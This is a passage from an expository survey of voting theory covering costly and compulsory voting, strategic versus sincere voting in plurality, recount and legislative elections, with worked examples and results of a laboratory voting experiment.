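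The underdog effect narrows the winner's lead without reversing it. In a large Poisson electorate, the ratio of the two sides' votes is the ratio of their total stakes raised to the power of two thirds. An electorate that favours A by 60 to 40, with the same average stake on both sides, would split its votes about 57 to 43. When everyone had the same cost, as in the example from the early turnout models, the two sides received equal votes, so the result depends on how costs vary. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan give conditions on values, costs and the size of the electorate that guarantee the election produces the choice with the greater total benefit, and show that it can fail to do so when those conditions don't hold.

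### Supermajority rules

Only simple majority rule has this property. Krishna and Morgan show that when A needs two thirds of the vote, everyone who votes is still sincere, but A wins a large election only if its supporters' total stake is more than four times that of B's supporters. This is the square of the two-to-one vote ratio that the rule requires. The extra factor of two arises because one vote for B offsets two for A, which makes a vote for B about twice as likely to matter and so raises turnout among B's supporters.

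The theorem in *Voluntary Voting*, where voters share an aim, covers only majority rule. Its central step also works for one extreme rule, under which A wins only if somebody votes for it and nobody votes against it. A vote for A then matters only if nobody else votes. A vote for B matters only if A has at least one vote and B has none. In a Poisson electorate, the second case is e<sup>*x*</sup> − 1 times as likely as the first, where *x* is A's expected number of votes. If that number is higher when A is the right choice, the second case is stronger evidence than the first that A is right, so again no voter can find both a vote for A and a vote for B worth casting.

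But sincere voters would still make mistakes under this rule, no matter how many there were. For A to win reliably when it is right, the expected number of votes must be large for A and almost zero for B. With sincere voting, each side's expected number of votes when B is right is a fixed multiple of its expected number when A is right. B would therefore also get almost no votes when B is right, and A would usually win.

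### Unequal starting odds and correlated costs

Krishna and Morgan assume that the two states are equally likely and write that unequal odds would not change their analysis. With unequal odds, people who choose to vote do still vote informatively, meaning that they follow their signals, but this is sincere only if a signal is strong enough to outweigh the starting odds. Suppose that A is 70 per cent likely to be right and that both signals are correct 60 per cent of the time. A voter with a B signal still thinks that A is 61 per cent likely to be right, so her sincere vote would be for A. In a large election, however, turnout adjusts so that a close result is evidence for B, and if she votes at all, she votes for B.

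The model also assumes that costs do not depend on signals. This might be false if, for example, evidence for B reached mainly people who lived far from a polling station. The argument for sincerity uses a voter's cost only to infer that her vote is worth something to her. A sincere equilibrium therefore still exists if voters with A signals and voters with B signals have different cost distributions, as long as both distributions start at zero. But voters with the weaker signal might then turn out at the higher rate, and the proof that no insincere equilibria exist would not cover every case. If everyone with one of the signals had a cost above some positive minimum, even a very large electorate would still make mistakes, because those people would vote only if few others did.

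## 2017 to 2019: three or more candidates when voting is costly

In Krishna and Morgan's model, with two alternatives and differently informed voters, the option to stay home leads everyone who votes to vote sincerely. Researchers disagreed about whether the same is true in a plurality race with three or more candidates. When everybody has to vote, supporters of a candidate with no real chance have a reason to vote for the contender they dislike less. Arzumanyan and Polborn concluded in 2017 that a cost of voting removes these strategic votes, because the people who would cast them stay home. In 2019 Dimitrios Xefteris proved, in *Strategic voting when participation is costly*, that large elections always have equilibria in which many people vote strategically. The two models make different assumptions about how voting costs and the strength of preferences vary among voters.

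### Equal costs and two contenders

Arzumanyan and Polborn's main model has three candidates and a Poisson electorate. Every citizen values a win for her first choice at 1, her second choice at λ and her last choice at 0, and everyone has the same voting cost, *c*. Citizens differ only in how they rank the candidates, and each of the six possible rankings has some supporters.

Suppose everyone expects only A and B to receive votes. The value of a vote for A depends on the voter's stake, the difference between what A and B are worth to her. Her stake is 1 if she ranks A first and B last, 1 − λ if she ranks A first and B second, and λ if she ranks C first and A second.

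As in any large two-candidate election with a common cost, only some of the keenest citizens (those with a stake of 1) vote, so these citizens must be indifferent between voting and abstaining. A vote is therefore worth exactly *c* to them and less than *c* to everyone else. C's supporters abstain, and so do A's supporters who rank B second. (Arzumanyan and Polborn mistakenly say in their introduction that the less keen citizens prefer to participate, but their analysis is correct on this point.) Everyone who votes does so sincerely, but only two of the six kinds of citizen ever vote.

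Because costs and stakes are equal on both sides, A and B expect the same number of votes and each wins half the time, however popular they are. If *c* is at most ¼ and the electorate is large enough, each pair of candidates has exactly one equilibrium of this kind. The limit on *c* ensures that enough people vote to make C hopeless. At a cost of 0.3, A and B would each expect only about 0.7 votes. A C-supporter who saw little difference between A and B could then gain about 0.37 by voting for C, which is more than the cost, so she would vote.

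### The three-way tie

There are also equilibria in which all three candidates expect the same number of votes and each wins a third of the time. They exist in large electorates if

*c* ≤ ⅔(1 − λ/2).

The right side is what a citizen gains from voting if nobody else does. If she abstains too, the winner is drawn at random, which is worth (1 + λ)/3 to her on average, whereas her vote would make her favourite win. The limit is close to ⅔ when λ is close to zero, so a three-way tie can exist at costs too high for a two-candidate race, where a vote is never worth more than ½.

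Voters are sincere here for a different reason, namely that all three pairs of candidates are equally likely to be in a close race. A vote for a citizen's first choice gains 1 − λ in one of these races and 1 in another, while a vote for her second choice gains λ in one and loses 1 − λ in another. The two votes are therefore worth 2 − λ and 2λ − 1 in relative terms, so the sincere vote is worth more whenever λ is below 1. If λ is 0.9, the ratio is 1.1 to 0.8. Since a sincere vote is worth exactly *c*, the cost of voting, a strategic vote is worth less than *c*.

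The model determines how many votes each candidate expects, but not which supporters cast them. If A expects 100 votes, 90 might come from people who rank B second and 10 from people who rank C second, or 50 from each group. Arzumanyan and Polborn extend their results to any number of candidates, with any group of two or more as the contenders. Those who vote rank one contender first and the remaining contenders at the bottom. With five candidates, two contenders and all rankings equally common, only one citizen in ten would consider voting.

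The three-way tie is easy to upset. With λ = 0.5 and a cost of 0.02, the expected vote for each candidate is a little over 110. If people expected ten fewer votes for C, the value of a vote for C would fall from 0.02 to about 0.011, and all of C's supporters would stay home. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) finds a similar fragility in a model where all voters revise their choices at the same time. There, the race settles on two candidates after one round of revisions unless the runner-up starts within three votes of the third-placed candidate. Such near-ties are rare in a large electorate, even when the candidates are equally popular.

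### How strategic votes survive a cost

In Xefteris's model, each citizen draws a private voting cost from a continuous range that starts at zero, and a set of values for the candidates from a finite list. Some citizens may therefore care a great deal about the result while others hardly care. Xefteris proves that large elections have Duvergerian equilibria, in which only two candidates receive votes, and that a substantial share of those votes comes from people who prefer another candidate.

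The proof first removes every candidate except A and B from the ballot. Citizens can then vote for whichever of the two they prefer or stay home, and a fixed-point argument like Krishna and Morgan's shows that this two-candidate election has an equilibrium in cutoff costs.

Xefteris then adds the other candidates back. If nobody else votes for C, a single vote for C can matter only if neither A nor B has more than one vote. Because some people have voting costs close to zero, the expected number of votes for A and B grows with the electorate, and a vote for C soon becomes far less likely to matter than a vote in a close race between A and B. When the expected number of votes is 200 for each of A and B, the probability that neither gets more than one is below 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>. A C-supporter who prefers A to B, or B to A, therefore gets more from voting for that candidate than from voting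 for C. The equilibrium of the two-candidate election remains an equilibrium when all the candidates run.

Strategic voters do not disappear as the electorate grows. All cutoffs shrink, but they stay proportional to stakes, so a citizen with half the stake of another always has half the cutoff. Near zero, the share of people with costs below a cutoff is roughly proportional to that cutoff. C-supporters with half the stake of the keenest citizens therefore turn out at about half their rate, however large the electorate is.

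### One electorate with equal and unequal costs

To see the difference, suppose that in an electorate of 1,200 each of the six rankings has an expected 200 supporters, λ is 0.5 and only A and B are in contention. A and B each expect about 200 votes, whether everybody has a voting cost of 0.02 or costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.04. A vote that might swing the result from B to A is then worth 0.02 to a citizen with a full stake.

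| Ranking | Value of a vote for A | Turnout if all costs are 0.02 | Turnout if costs run from 0 to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0.02 | 99% | 50%, for A |
| A, B, C | 0.01 | none | 25%, for A |
| C, A, B | 0.01 | none | 25%, for A |

The same figures apply to B and the three opposite rankings. If every voter's cost is 0.02, a C-supporter abstains because her vote is worth only 0.01. If costs vary but still average 0.02, the quarter of C's supporters with costs below 0.01 vote for their second choice, and they cast a quarter of all the votes.

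If costs were equal in an electorate ten times as large, each candidate would still get about 200 votes, all of them sincere. If costs were unequal, each candidate would expect about 930 votes. Only 12 per cent of C's supporters would vote, but they would still cast a quarter of all votes.

The figure of a quarter depends on λ. If costs are evenly spread and all rankings are equally common, strategic votes make up λ/2 of the total. If λ were 0.8, C's supporters would cast 40 per cent of the votes. They would also turn out at four times the rate of A- and B-supporters who rank C last, because citizens who rank C last would be fairly content with either A or B.

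### How far the two results conflict

In the abstract of a 2018 working paper, Xefteris described the theorem as contrary to recent claims that strategic voting cannot occur when participation is costly. In the published version, it "qualifies" claims made in "more confined setups", which is fairer because both theorems can be true. But Arzumanyan and Polborn also omitted the restrictions on their result when they described it as showing that there is no strategic voting in multi-candidate elections with costly voting, which is wrong as a general statement.

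They argued that slightly unequal costs would not lead to strategic voting, because the pivot probabilities would change only a little and a sincere vote would still be better. This argument concerns the three-way tie, while Xefteris's theorem concerns races between two contenders. By the desertion condition for three-candidate races, a voter with λ = 0.5 prefers her second choice to her first only if a close race between her second and last choices is four times as likely as each of the other two. Even with λ = 0.9, it has to be a third more likely. For most voters, small changes in cost would not make the probabilities nearly that unequal.

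Voting can also remain sincere in a two-way race when costs vary somewhat. Suppose that costs in the example are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.03 and that the electorate is 2,400. A full-stake vote is again worth 0.02. A C-supporter's vote is worth 0.01, which is no more than the lowest cost, so none of C's supporters gains by voting. In a larger electorate a vote is worth even less, so they still stay home. Strategic votes persist in large electorates when costs range down to zero, as Xefteris assumes.

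Unequal stakes can produce strategic votes even if everyone has the same voting cost. Suppose C's supporters have a stake of 0.9 in the choice between A and B, while the supporters of A and B have a stake of only 0.8. This might happen if C's supporters were radicals who feared one of the main parties more than moderates did. In a large electorate with equal costs, only those with the largest stake vote, so all the votes for A and B would come from people who prefer C. Arzumanyan and Polborn rule this out by assuming that a citizen whose first and last choices are the two contenders always has the largest stake.

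Their result also holds only if the electorate is large enough. With only 40 people holding each ranking and a common cost of 0.02, all the full-stake citizens would vote, and voting would still be worth more than its cost to citizens with half the stake. Those citizens would start to vote too, and some of them could be C-supporters voting strategically.

The disagreement is therefore about who has the highest stake relative to the cost of voting. In a large election, only these people vote, and they all vote sincerely only if none of them supports a hopeless candidate.

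### Which assumptions fit real elections

Xefteris's assumptions are closer to real elections. Gersbach and colleagues list costs such as registering, travelling, waiting and understanding the issues, which differ between a retired person who lives beside a polling station and a parent working two shifts. Strength of preference also varies, and when voting is costly it helps determine who turns out. Bouton and Ogden criticise pivotal-voter models because in them strength of preference has no effect on behaviour in large elections. Their criticism holds when everybody votes.

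A citizen who votes out of duty, as Riker and Ordeshook describe, also votes despite the cost when her favourite has no realistic chance of winning. If she cares about the result, she has the same reason to switch to a stronger candidate as a voter under compulsory voting. Arzumanyan and Polborn acknowledge that strategic voting can return when voting is compulsory or its cost is so low that everyone votes.

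The prediction that all contenders have an equal chance of winning is also hard to reconcile with real elections, many of which have a clear favourite. Arzumanyan and Polborn recognise that this prediction depends on equal costs and stakes. If some citizens had lower costs or cared more, the candidate they prefer would be more likely to win in the equilibria where that candidate is a contender.

Still, Xefteris proves only that equilibria with strategic votes exist. The theorem does not identify which two candidates will be the contenders or rule out equilibria in which more than two receive votes. In both Arzumanyan and Polborn's argument and Xefteris's, a cost reduces strategic voting by discouraging people with less at stake. In the example with unequal costs, three quarters of C's supporters stay home, whereas all of them would vote strategically if everyone had to vote.

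### A divided opposition

The difference matters most when two opposition parties face one incumbent. Aköz and Zakharov (2020), in *Polarized Electorate and Turnout*, study this case with voting costs that range from zero upwards. An opposition citizen values a win by her own party at 1, by the other opposition party at λ and by the incumbent at 0. Incumbent supporters dislike both opposition parties equally. A revised version of the paper appeared as *Electoral turnout with divided opposition* (2023).

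If the opposition unites behind one of its two parties, supporters of the other still vote for that party, but less often. In a large election, the side with the larger total stake almost certainly wins, as in Krishna and Morgan's two-candidate model. Suppose 45 per cent of citizens support the incumbent and 27.5 per cent support each opposition party. With λ = 0.5, the united opposition's total stake is 27.5 + 13.75, or 41.25, against the incumbent's 45, so the incumbent wins although 55 per cent of citizens would prefer either opposition party to it. With λ = 0.7, the opposition's total is 46.75 and it wins. When the two opposition parties are equally popular, the incumbent wins if its share of citizens exceeds (1 + λ)/(3 + λ).

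The calculation is the same if the abandoned party stays on the ballot and nobody thinks it can win. That case is one of Xefteris's equilibria, and with λ = 0.5, a third of the votes for the leading opposition party are strategic.

Aköz and Zakharov also ask whether the opposition could stay divided, with all three parties receiving sincere votes. They conclude that in a large electorate this requires an exact relation between the sizes of the three camps and the value of λ. This condition cannot be right as the working paper states it. If λ is zero, opposition citizens are indifferent between the other two parties and never gain by voting for either. A sincere equilibrium then exists whatever the sizes of the camps, by the same fixed-point argument as before, but the condition rules out nearly all of these cases, including three camps of equal size. An exact relation is probably not needed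 when λ is positive either, because a lead too small to show up in vote shares can still make one kind of close race much more likely than another.

When the divided equilibrium exists, Aköz and Zakharov put the incumbent's chance of winning at one third. They infer that the opposition might do better to stay divided if the incumbent's camp is large enough to beat a united opposition. This advice is weak because it relies on a near-exact three-way tie, which a small change in expectations can upset, and because near-equal vote shares in a large election do not ensure equal chances of winning.

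Their argument for division is stronger under proportional representation, which they model by making each party's chance of getting its policy equal to its share of the vote. Each vote for a citizen's favourite then slightly raises that party's chance, so everyone who votes does so sincerely. In the example with λ = 0.5, the incumbent would get about 51 per cent of the vote against a united opposition but 44 per cent against a divided one, because more opposition citizens turn out when they can vote for the party they like best.

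### Polarization and turnout

Aköz and Zakharov interpret a rise in λ as growing polarization between the government and opposition camps, because the opposition parties then seem more alike compared with the incumbent. When the opposition is united and the election is winner-take-all, polarization raises turnout on both sides if the opposition has the smaller total stake, because the race becomes closer. If the opposition is already ahead, polarization lowers turnout on both sides. An incumbent whose base has become the smaller one may therefore fail to mobilise supporters by stirring up hostility.

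When two equally popular opposition parties compete separately, a rise in λ reduces opposition turnout. Each party's supporters care less about which of the two wins, so they have less reason to bear the cost of voting. If voting were compulsory, the same change would make them more willing to switch to the other opposition party.

Aköz and Zakharov use Turkey's 2019 mayoral elections to illustrate the case for a united opposition. In Ankara and Istanbul, two opposition parties backed joint candidates and the pro-Kurdish HDP ran no candidate. The joint candidates won with 50.9 per cent of the vote in Ankara and 48.8 per cent in Istanbul, ending 25 years of control by the ruling party and its predecessors. These results are consistent with the prediction that a large opposition gains by uniting, but Aköz and Zakharov acknowledge that many other things affected them.

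Polarization can also be a gap between the parties' own platforms. Arzumanyan (2025), in *Exploring voter turnout dynamics in polarized elections*, studies two parties whose supporters follow the voting rule that is best for their group, and finds that expected turnout is always positive when the platforms differ, even though voting is costly. In Wolf and Meir's two-candidate model, abstention also affects the platforms. If citizens also become less willing to vote as their own candidate moves away from them, the candidates move further apart to keep their more extreme supporters, even when overall turnout does not change. Wolf and Meir cite Dreyer and Bauer's study of eleven Western European countries between 1977 and 2016, which found that parties took more extreme positions as their electorates polarized, especially where turnout was low. In Wolf and Meir's own model, however, low turnout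 has no effect by itself.

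## 2011 to 2025: when being pivotal means something else

Voting costs affect sincerity by changing who turns out. A voter's best choice also depends on what she would learn from a close result and on what her vote can change, and four models from 2011 to 2025 change one of these. In two of them, people in a large election vote according to their own evidence even though everyone must vote. In the other two, voting is free, but a vote affects more than who wins locally, and some people do better by supporting a party they like less.

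### Voters without evidence

Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting can fail to be an equilibrium because a tie may be strong evidence about which alternative is right. Suppose that 2,001 people must vote and that, as in the earlier example with nine voters, each person's signal is correct with probability 0.9 if A is right and 0.6 if B is right. If the other 2,000 vote sincerely, a tie among them favours B by about 10<sup>426</sup> to 1, which far outweighs any voter's own signal.

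Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, reverse this result by adding voters who have no signal and making their number uncertain. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that everyone has a signal and a 1 per cent chance that nine voters in ten have none, so that on average fewer than 1 per cent of voters lack one. Suppose also that everyone with a signal votes sincerely, and that those without one vote for A with probability 0.483.

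| | A's expected share if A is right | A's expected share if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a signal | 90% | 40% |
| Nine in ten have no signal | 52.5% | 47.5% |

A tie is much more likely if most voters have no signal, because A's expected share is then close to one half in either state. A voter with a signal who imagines a tie should consider this case at least 44 trillion times as likely as the other. In this case, a tie is equally likely whether A or B is right, because A's expected shares in the two states are equally far from one half. A tie therefore gives her almost no evidence about which alternative is right, and she should follow her signal.

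The voters without evidence also have no reason to change what they do. A tie favours neither alternative, so they are indifferent between the two votes. They could not all vote the same way in equilibrium, because a close result would then be evidence for the other alternative.

With these numbers, it is an equilibrium for everyone with a signal to vote sincerely if there are at least 351 voters. If the chance that most voters lack evidence is only one in a million, the minimum rises to 831. With at least three voters but fewer than the minimum, a voter with an A signal does better by voting for B.

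In a 2014 draft, Acharya and Meirowitz made a weaker claim. The extra voters in that draft do not care who wins, so they are willing to vote with any probability, including one that makes sincerity a best response for everyone else. The draft proves that sincere equilibria are "generic", meaning that arbitrarily close to any case the model covers, there is another in which a large enough electorate has a sincere equilibrium, and small further changes do not remove it. It does not establish whether the same electorate also has insincere equilibria. Under the published theorem, voters with signals in a large enough electorate are sincere in every equilibrium in which voters of the same type behave alike, except those in which everyone votes for the same alternative.

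In 1997, Feddersen and Pesendorfer had already studied uncertainty about the make-up of the electorate. In their model, the voters who ignore evidence vote out of fixed habit, so informed voters must do the balancing, and the election can produce the wrong result. In Acharya and Meirowitz's model, the voters without evidence do the balancing, so informed voters can vote sincerely.

The draft's proof requires some chance that more than half of the electorate is indifferent. That chance may be very small, and it matters only because a tie among well-informed voters is even less likely. A real voter would have to judge correctly which of two nearly impossible events is more likely. But the standard argument for insincere voting requires similar reasoning, and Acharya and Meirowitz note that few people who study real elections believe that voters in large electorates vote against their information.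 Their model at least shows that the standard argument depends on voters being certain about one another.

The draft also assumes that most signals point to the right alternative in each state, which excludes Han and colleagues' pandemic example, where most voters get a high signal even when the risk is low. It does not allow abstention either. If it did, the swing voter's curse implies that voters who have no evidence and are indifferent between A and B would usually prefer to stay home, so they would not produce the ties that make sincere voting safe. Sincere voting would then have to result from abstention among informed voters, as in Krishna and Morgan's model.

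### A costly recount

*Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) changes what a single vote can do. Its election has three thresholds for A's share of the vote. A wins outright if its share is above the upper threshold, and B wins outright if A's share is below the lower one. A share between the two triggers a recount, which imposes a cost on every voter, and A then wins if its share is above the middle threshold. The recount always confirms the first count, so its only effect is the cost.

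A vote can now matter in three ways. At the middle threshold, it decides who wins, as usual. At the upper threshold, a vote for A gives A an outright win and saves everyone a recount that A would have won anyway. At the lower threshold, a vote for B does the same for B.

Suppose signals are correct with probability 0.7 if A is right and 0.6 if B is right, and the thresholds are 45, 50 and 65.3 per cent. If 1,000 others vote sincerely, the chances that their vote falls exactly on each threshold are roughly as follows.

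| A's share among the others | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 in 10<sup>60</sup> | 1 in 6,800 |
| 50% | 1 in 10<sup>39</sup> | 1 in 29 billion |
| 65.3% | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 10<sup>58</sup> |

A's expected share is 70 per cent if A is right and 40 per cent if B is right, so in each state the threshold nearest the expected share is the one where an extra vote for the right alternative avoids a recount. Even if a voter's loss from a recount is only 1 per cent of what she has at stake in the result, the chance of avoiding one far outweighs the chance of changing the winner, by a factor of about 40,000 when B is right.

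The two thresholds that matter, one in each state, are about equally likely to be decisive, so a voter's own signal determines which one matters more to them. A voter with an A signal puts the odds that A is right at 1.75 to 1 and votes for A, while one with a B signal puts the odds that B is right at 2 to 1 and votes for B. Under ordinary majority rule, sincere voting with these signals stops being an equilibrium in a group of eleven. Here it is still an equilibrium with 1,001 voters, and fewer than one election in 500 goes to a recount.

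Damiano and colleagues call a vote sincere if it follows the voter's signal, even if she prefers the other alternative. Some voters in their model want the opposite of what the majority wants, so evidence that the majority should choose A makes them hope that B wins. They still vote for A after an A signal, because they also want to avoid a recount. The recount rule therefore makes everyone's vote informative, although these voters are insincere in the ordinary sense.

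It also requires very precise thresholds. In the limit, for each lower threshold there is at most one upper threshold at which the two relevant chances shrink at the same rate. In the example with 1,000 others, sincere voting is an equilibrium only if the upper threshold is between about 65.1 and 65.5 per cent, a range of five or six votes. The range stays about that many votes wide as the electorate grows, so with a million voters it would cover about 0.0006 of a percentage point. Whoever writes the rule would have to know how accurate voters' information is to find this range.

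A small error, however, has only a small effect on behaviour. If the upper threshold were 66 per cent, everyone with an A signal in a large electorate would still vote sincerely, and only about 0.8 per cent of those with B signals would vote for A. Damiano and colleagues show that such an election still has an equilibrium in which the right choice almost always wins. But the familiar kind of recount rule, which applies only when the result is very close to a tie, would do little to encourage sincere voting. With thresholds of 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, about 9 per cent of voters with A signals would vote for B, the same as with no recount.

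The cost of the recount can be tiny. Even a fixed total, divided among all the voters, is enough in a large election, because the chance of a tie falls much faster than each person's share of the cost. A second round of voting could replace the recount, as long as people dislike voting again. Damiano and colleagues also allow for uninformed voters who split unpredictably between the candidates. The method then works only if an alternative's worst possible result when it is right is still better than its result when it is wrong, and some equilibria that lead to wrong choices may survive.

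### Votes as messages

In these two models, as in the earlier ones, the winner's policy is fixed before the vote. Joseph McMurray's *Voting as communicating* (2017) instead lets the winner learn from the count. Policies range from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and one of them is best for everybody. Each citizen has a hunch about where it lies and knows how reliable that hunch is. The winner also wants the best policy, and after the election she adopts her best estimate of it. A narrow win for the right suggests that the best policy is just right of centre, while a landslide justifies a policy further to the right.

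With two candidates and no abstention, there is an equilibrium in which citizens with hunches on the left vote for the left candidate and the rest vote for the right one. Every vote moves policy a little. The two candidates would respond to a given vote count in the same way, so it makes no difference who wins, and pivot probabilities play no part in the equilibrium.

Abstention and additional parties give citizens more messages to choose from. In the simplest case, there is one citizen, and the best policy is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Her hunch is correct with probability (1 + *q*)/2, where *q* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If her hunch is 1, the best policy given what she knows is *q*. The winner sees her vote but not her *q*, so it sets policy as if her *q* were the average among people who vote that way. In equilibrium, she votes if *q* is above one third, and a vote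 for the party on the right moves policy from 0 to two thirds. If her *q* is 0.2, she prefers policy to stay at 0, so she abstains even though voting is free.

McMurray calls this the signaling voter's curse. Unlike the swing voter's curse, it does not depend on a close result. It also persists with more citizens. With 20, those with a *q* below about 0.41 abstain and turnout is 59 per cent.

We can now add a more extreme party on each side. A vote for the moderate party on the one citizen's side moves policy to 0.4, and a vote for the extreme party moves it to 0.8. She abstains if her *q* is below 0.2, votes for the moderate party if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and votes for the extreme party if it is higher. If her *q* is 0.65, she votes for the extreme party even though its message is stronger than her own view, because 0.65 is closer to 0.8 than to 0.4.

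In a larger electorate, votes for an extreme party can influence policy even if it has no chance of winning, because the winner takes them into account too. McMurray's example is an American on the left who votes Green. That vote pushes a winning Democrat further left than another Democratic vote would, and it also does more to moderate a winning Republican. All the parties therefore receive votes, contrary to Duverger's argument about wasted votes.

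This gives a citizen who likes the Greens best, but would otherwise desert them, a reason to vote sincerely. It also gives a citizen who would rather be governed by the Democrats, but wants them to move left, a reason to vote insincerely for the Greens. The model can't be used to tell which effect is larger, because its candidates are identical and its voters don't mind who wins, which McMurray admits is unrealistic. If the Democrat and the Republican would govern differently, voting Green sends a message but risks helping the one the voter likes less to win. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) models votes on a proposal in which each voter considers both the message and the effect on the result.

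Some ballots let people vote for a smaller party without taking a vote away from the major candidate they prefer. In New York's 2010 election for governor, people could vote for Andrew Cuomo or Carl Paladino on the line of a major party or of a smaller party that had endorsed him. Each candidate received more than a tenth of his votes on the smaller parties' lines. We would expect this if voters wanted to send a message safely, but also if they were loyal to a smaller party.

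The evidence that politicians respond to margins can also be explained in other ways. McMurray points out that after heavy Republican losses in the 2006 midterm elections, President George W. Bush announced the defence secretary's resignation and promised to seek common ground with the Democrats. Bush could not run again, so he was not trying to win the next election. But the Democrats were about to control Congress, so he had to deal with them whatever the results implied about policy.

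### Two parties and two issues

Niall Hughes's *Strategic Voting in Two-Party Legislative Elections* (*American Economic Review*, December 2025) shows that the dominance argument for two alternatives does not guarantee sincere voting in two-party elections, even when voters know what they want. A voter in a legislative election chooses between two candidates, but if the legislature decides two issues, there are four possible outcomes.

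In the model, one issue divides left from right and the other is a reform that can pass or fail. Candidates must take their party's position on the first issue but may take either side on the second. The legislature settles each issue by a separate majority vote. A voter cares only about what the legislature decides, not about who represents her.

Suppose there are three districts. One voter values a left-wing majority at 10 and the defeat of the reform at 1. In her district, the left candidate supports the reform and the right candidate opposes it. She would choose the left candidate if the winner could decide policy alone. In the second district both candidates support the reform, and in the third both oppose it, so her district always decides whether it passes.

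| Seats the left wins elsewhere | If her district elects the left candidate | If her district elects the right candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Left majority, reform passes: 10 | Left majority, reform fails: 11 |
| One | Left majority, reform passes: 10 | Right majority, reform fails: 1 |
| None | Right majority, reform passes: 0 | Right majority, reform fails: 1 |

If the left wins both of the other seats, electing the right-wing candidate gives her everything she wants. A sincere vote is better only if the left wins exactly one of them. Suppose the left's expected vote share is 55 per cent in both districts. With about 100 voters in each, the chance that it wins exactly one seat is 27 per cent, and she should vote sincerely. With 1,000 voters in each, that chance is about 0.16 per cent. She should then vote for the right-wing candidate unless she cares more than 600 times as much about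 the left-right issue as about the reform.

In a large election, one kind of pivotal event is almost always far more likely than the others, for the same reason that one pair of front-runners dominates a large plurality race. The voter should therefore consider only the issue that her district is most likely to decide, even if she cares little about it. In a 2022 working paper with the same title, Hughes estimates how many voters a district needs for this to hold. 80 voters can be enough even if some outcomes matter 1,000 times as much to a voter as others, and 800 can be enough if her district is also almost equally likely to decide either issue.

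A district can also decide both issues at once, as in the example when the left wins one seat elsewhere. If this is the most likely way for the district to matter, a voter there is choosing between two complete packages and does best to vote sincerely. Hughes regards such cases as rare. For the 435-seat US House of Representatives, he counts 218 seat distributions in the working paper in which a district would decide both issues and 94,612 in which it would decide only one. The published version adds uncertainty about the electorate of one district, and Hughes shows in its online appendix that voters there may have to consider the possibility of deciding both issues.

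Candidates choose their positions in response, which limits where insincere votes occur. If the local majority on the reform is larger than the local majority on left and right, both candidates take the popular side of the reform. Everyone in that district then votes sincerely, on left and right alone. In the other districts, the candidates nearly always take opposite sides on the reform, and the majority agrees with the favourite on both issues. Voters there who agree with each candidate on one issue may have to vote insincerely.

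Even so, a large legislative election produces the policy on each issue that most voters prefer in a majority of districts. An election for a single office does not guarantee this, even though everyone votes sincerely, because each candidate offers a package of policies and the voters who care most about the reform can have too much influence.

Hughes applies the argument to Britain's 2019 general election, in which some tactical-voting groups wanted to prevent a Conservative majority and others wanted to prevent Brexit, and their advice often conflicted. The argument implies that the groups should have agreed in each constituency to concentrate on whichever majority that constituency was more likely to change. But this assumes that members of parliament vote on each issue separately and do not have to follow a party line. If each party required all its legislators to take the same position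 on the reform, only two outcomes would be possible, and a sincere vote would again be the best choice.

Voting is free in Hughes's model, but adding a cost would not make the voter in the example sincere. With 1,000 voters in each of the other districts, voting for the left candidate would make her worse off on average even if voting were free, so she will either vote for the right or stay home.

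## Laboratory tests of sincere and strategic voting

Election returns do not show each voter's preferences, information or cost of voting, so they cannot show directly whether she voted sincerely. Experimenters can set all three in a laboratory. They give each subject a signal or a ranking of the candidates, pay her according to who wins, and compare her choices with the equilibrium.

### Compulsory and voluntary voting compared

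The most direct test of Krishna and Morgan's result is an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, who ran twelve sessions with 18 different students in each. In each of 20 rounds, a computer divided the 18 into two new groups of nine. One group got a jar with nine red balls and one blue ball, and the other got a jar with six blue balls and four red ones. The students didn't know which jar their group had. Each student drew one ball and then chose red or blue. Everyone in the group earned a dollar if the majority named the right jar, nothing if it named the wrong one, and 50 cents after a tie. This setup matches the earlier example with nine voters, with red as A and blue as B, so a red ball is the weaker signal.

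In four of the sessions, everyone had to choose a colour. In another four, subjects could pick "no choice" instead. In the last four, "no choice" also earned a bonus of 0 to 10 cents, which varied by person and round. Giving up this bonus was the cost of voting. The instructions did not mention voting, so that subjects would not act out of civic duty.

| Result, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets | Compulsory | Voluntary and free | Voluntary and costly |
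|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere votes, A signal | 89.6% (84.4%) | 95.1% (100%) | 95.6% (100%) |
| Sincere votes, B signal | 98.3% (100%) | 97.1% (100%) | 96.2% (100%) |
| Turnout, A signal | required | 71.3% (54.0%) | 40.8% (27.0%) |
| Turnout, B signal | required | 94.4% (100%) | 69.9% (55.0%) |
| Correct group decisions | 85.6% (90.3%) | 89.7% (93.1%) | 84.4% (85.4%) |

Insincere votes were most common among people with A signals who had to vote, as the theory predicts. Subjects in the same session influence one another, so the main tests compare session averages, with only four per treatment. Subjects with A signals were less sincere under compulsory voting than under costly voluntary voting (p = 0.011, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in 90 experiments). The difference between compulsory and free voluntary voting was clearer in the last ten rounds (p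 = 0.042) than over all 20 (p = 0.075). Bhattacharya and colleagues also compared the distributions of individual subjects' sincerity rates and found no significant difference between compulsory voting and either voluntary treatment.

In the free treatment, where the insincere equilibrium of compulsory voting still exists, subjects' behaviour was closer to the sincere equilibrium. Bhattacharya and colleagues fitted a simple model in which people follow an equilibrium most of the time and otherwise choose at random. The sincere equilibrium accounted for 91 per cent of behaviour, and the insincere one for 73 per cent.

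The experiment therefore supports the direction of Krishna and Morgan's prediction, but the effect was much smaller. The share of subjects with A signals who voted sincerely should have differed by 15.6 percentage points between compulsory and voluntary voting, but it differed by about six. Under compulsory voting, subjects also voted sincerely more often than was in their interest. If the other eight voted at the average rates in those sessions, a four-four split was about five times as likely when B was right as when A was right. This outweighs an A signal, which favours A by 2.25 to 1. A subject with an A signal would have gained about 3.5 cents on average by voting for B, but nine in ten voted for A.

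As a result, groups with the red jar were right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.8 per cent in equilibrium, and groups with the blue jar were right only 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 per cent. Overall, the groups with compulsory voting did slightly worse than the 86.6 per cent that nine fully sincere voters could expect, but this may be due to chance, since there were only 80 decisions for each jar.

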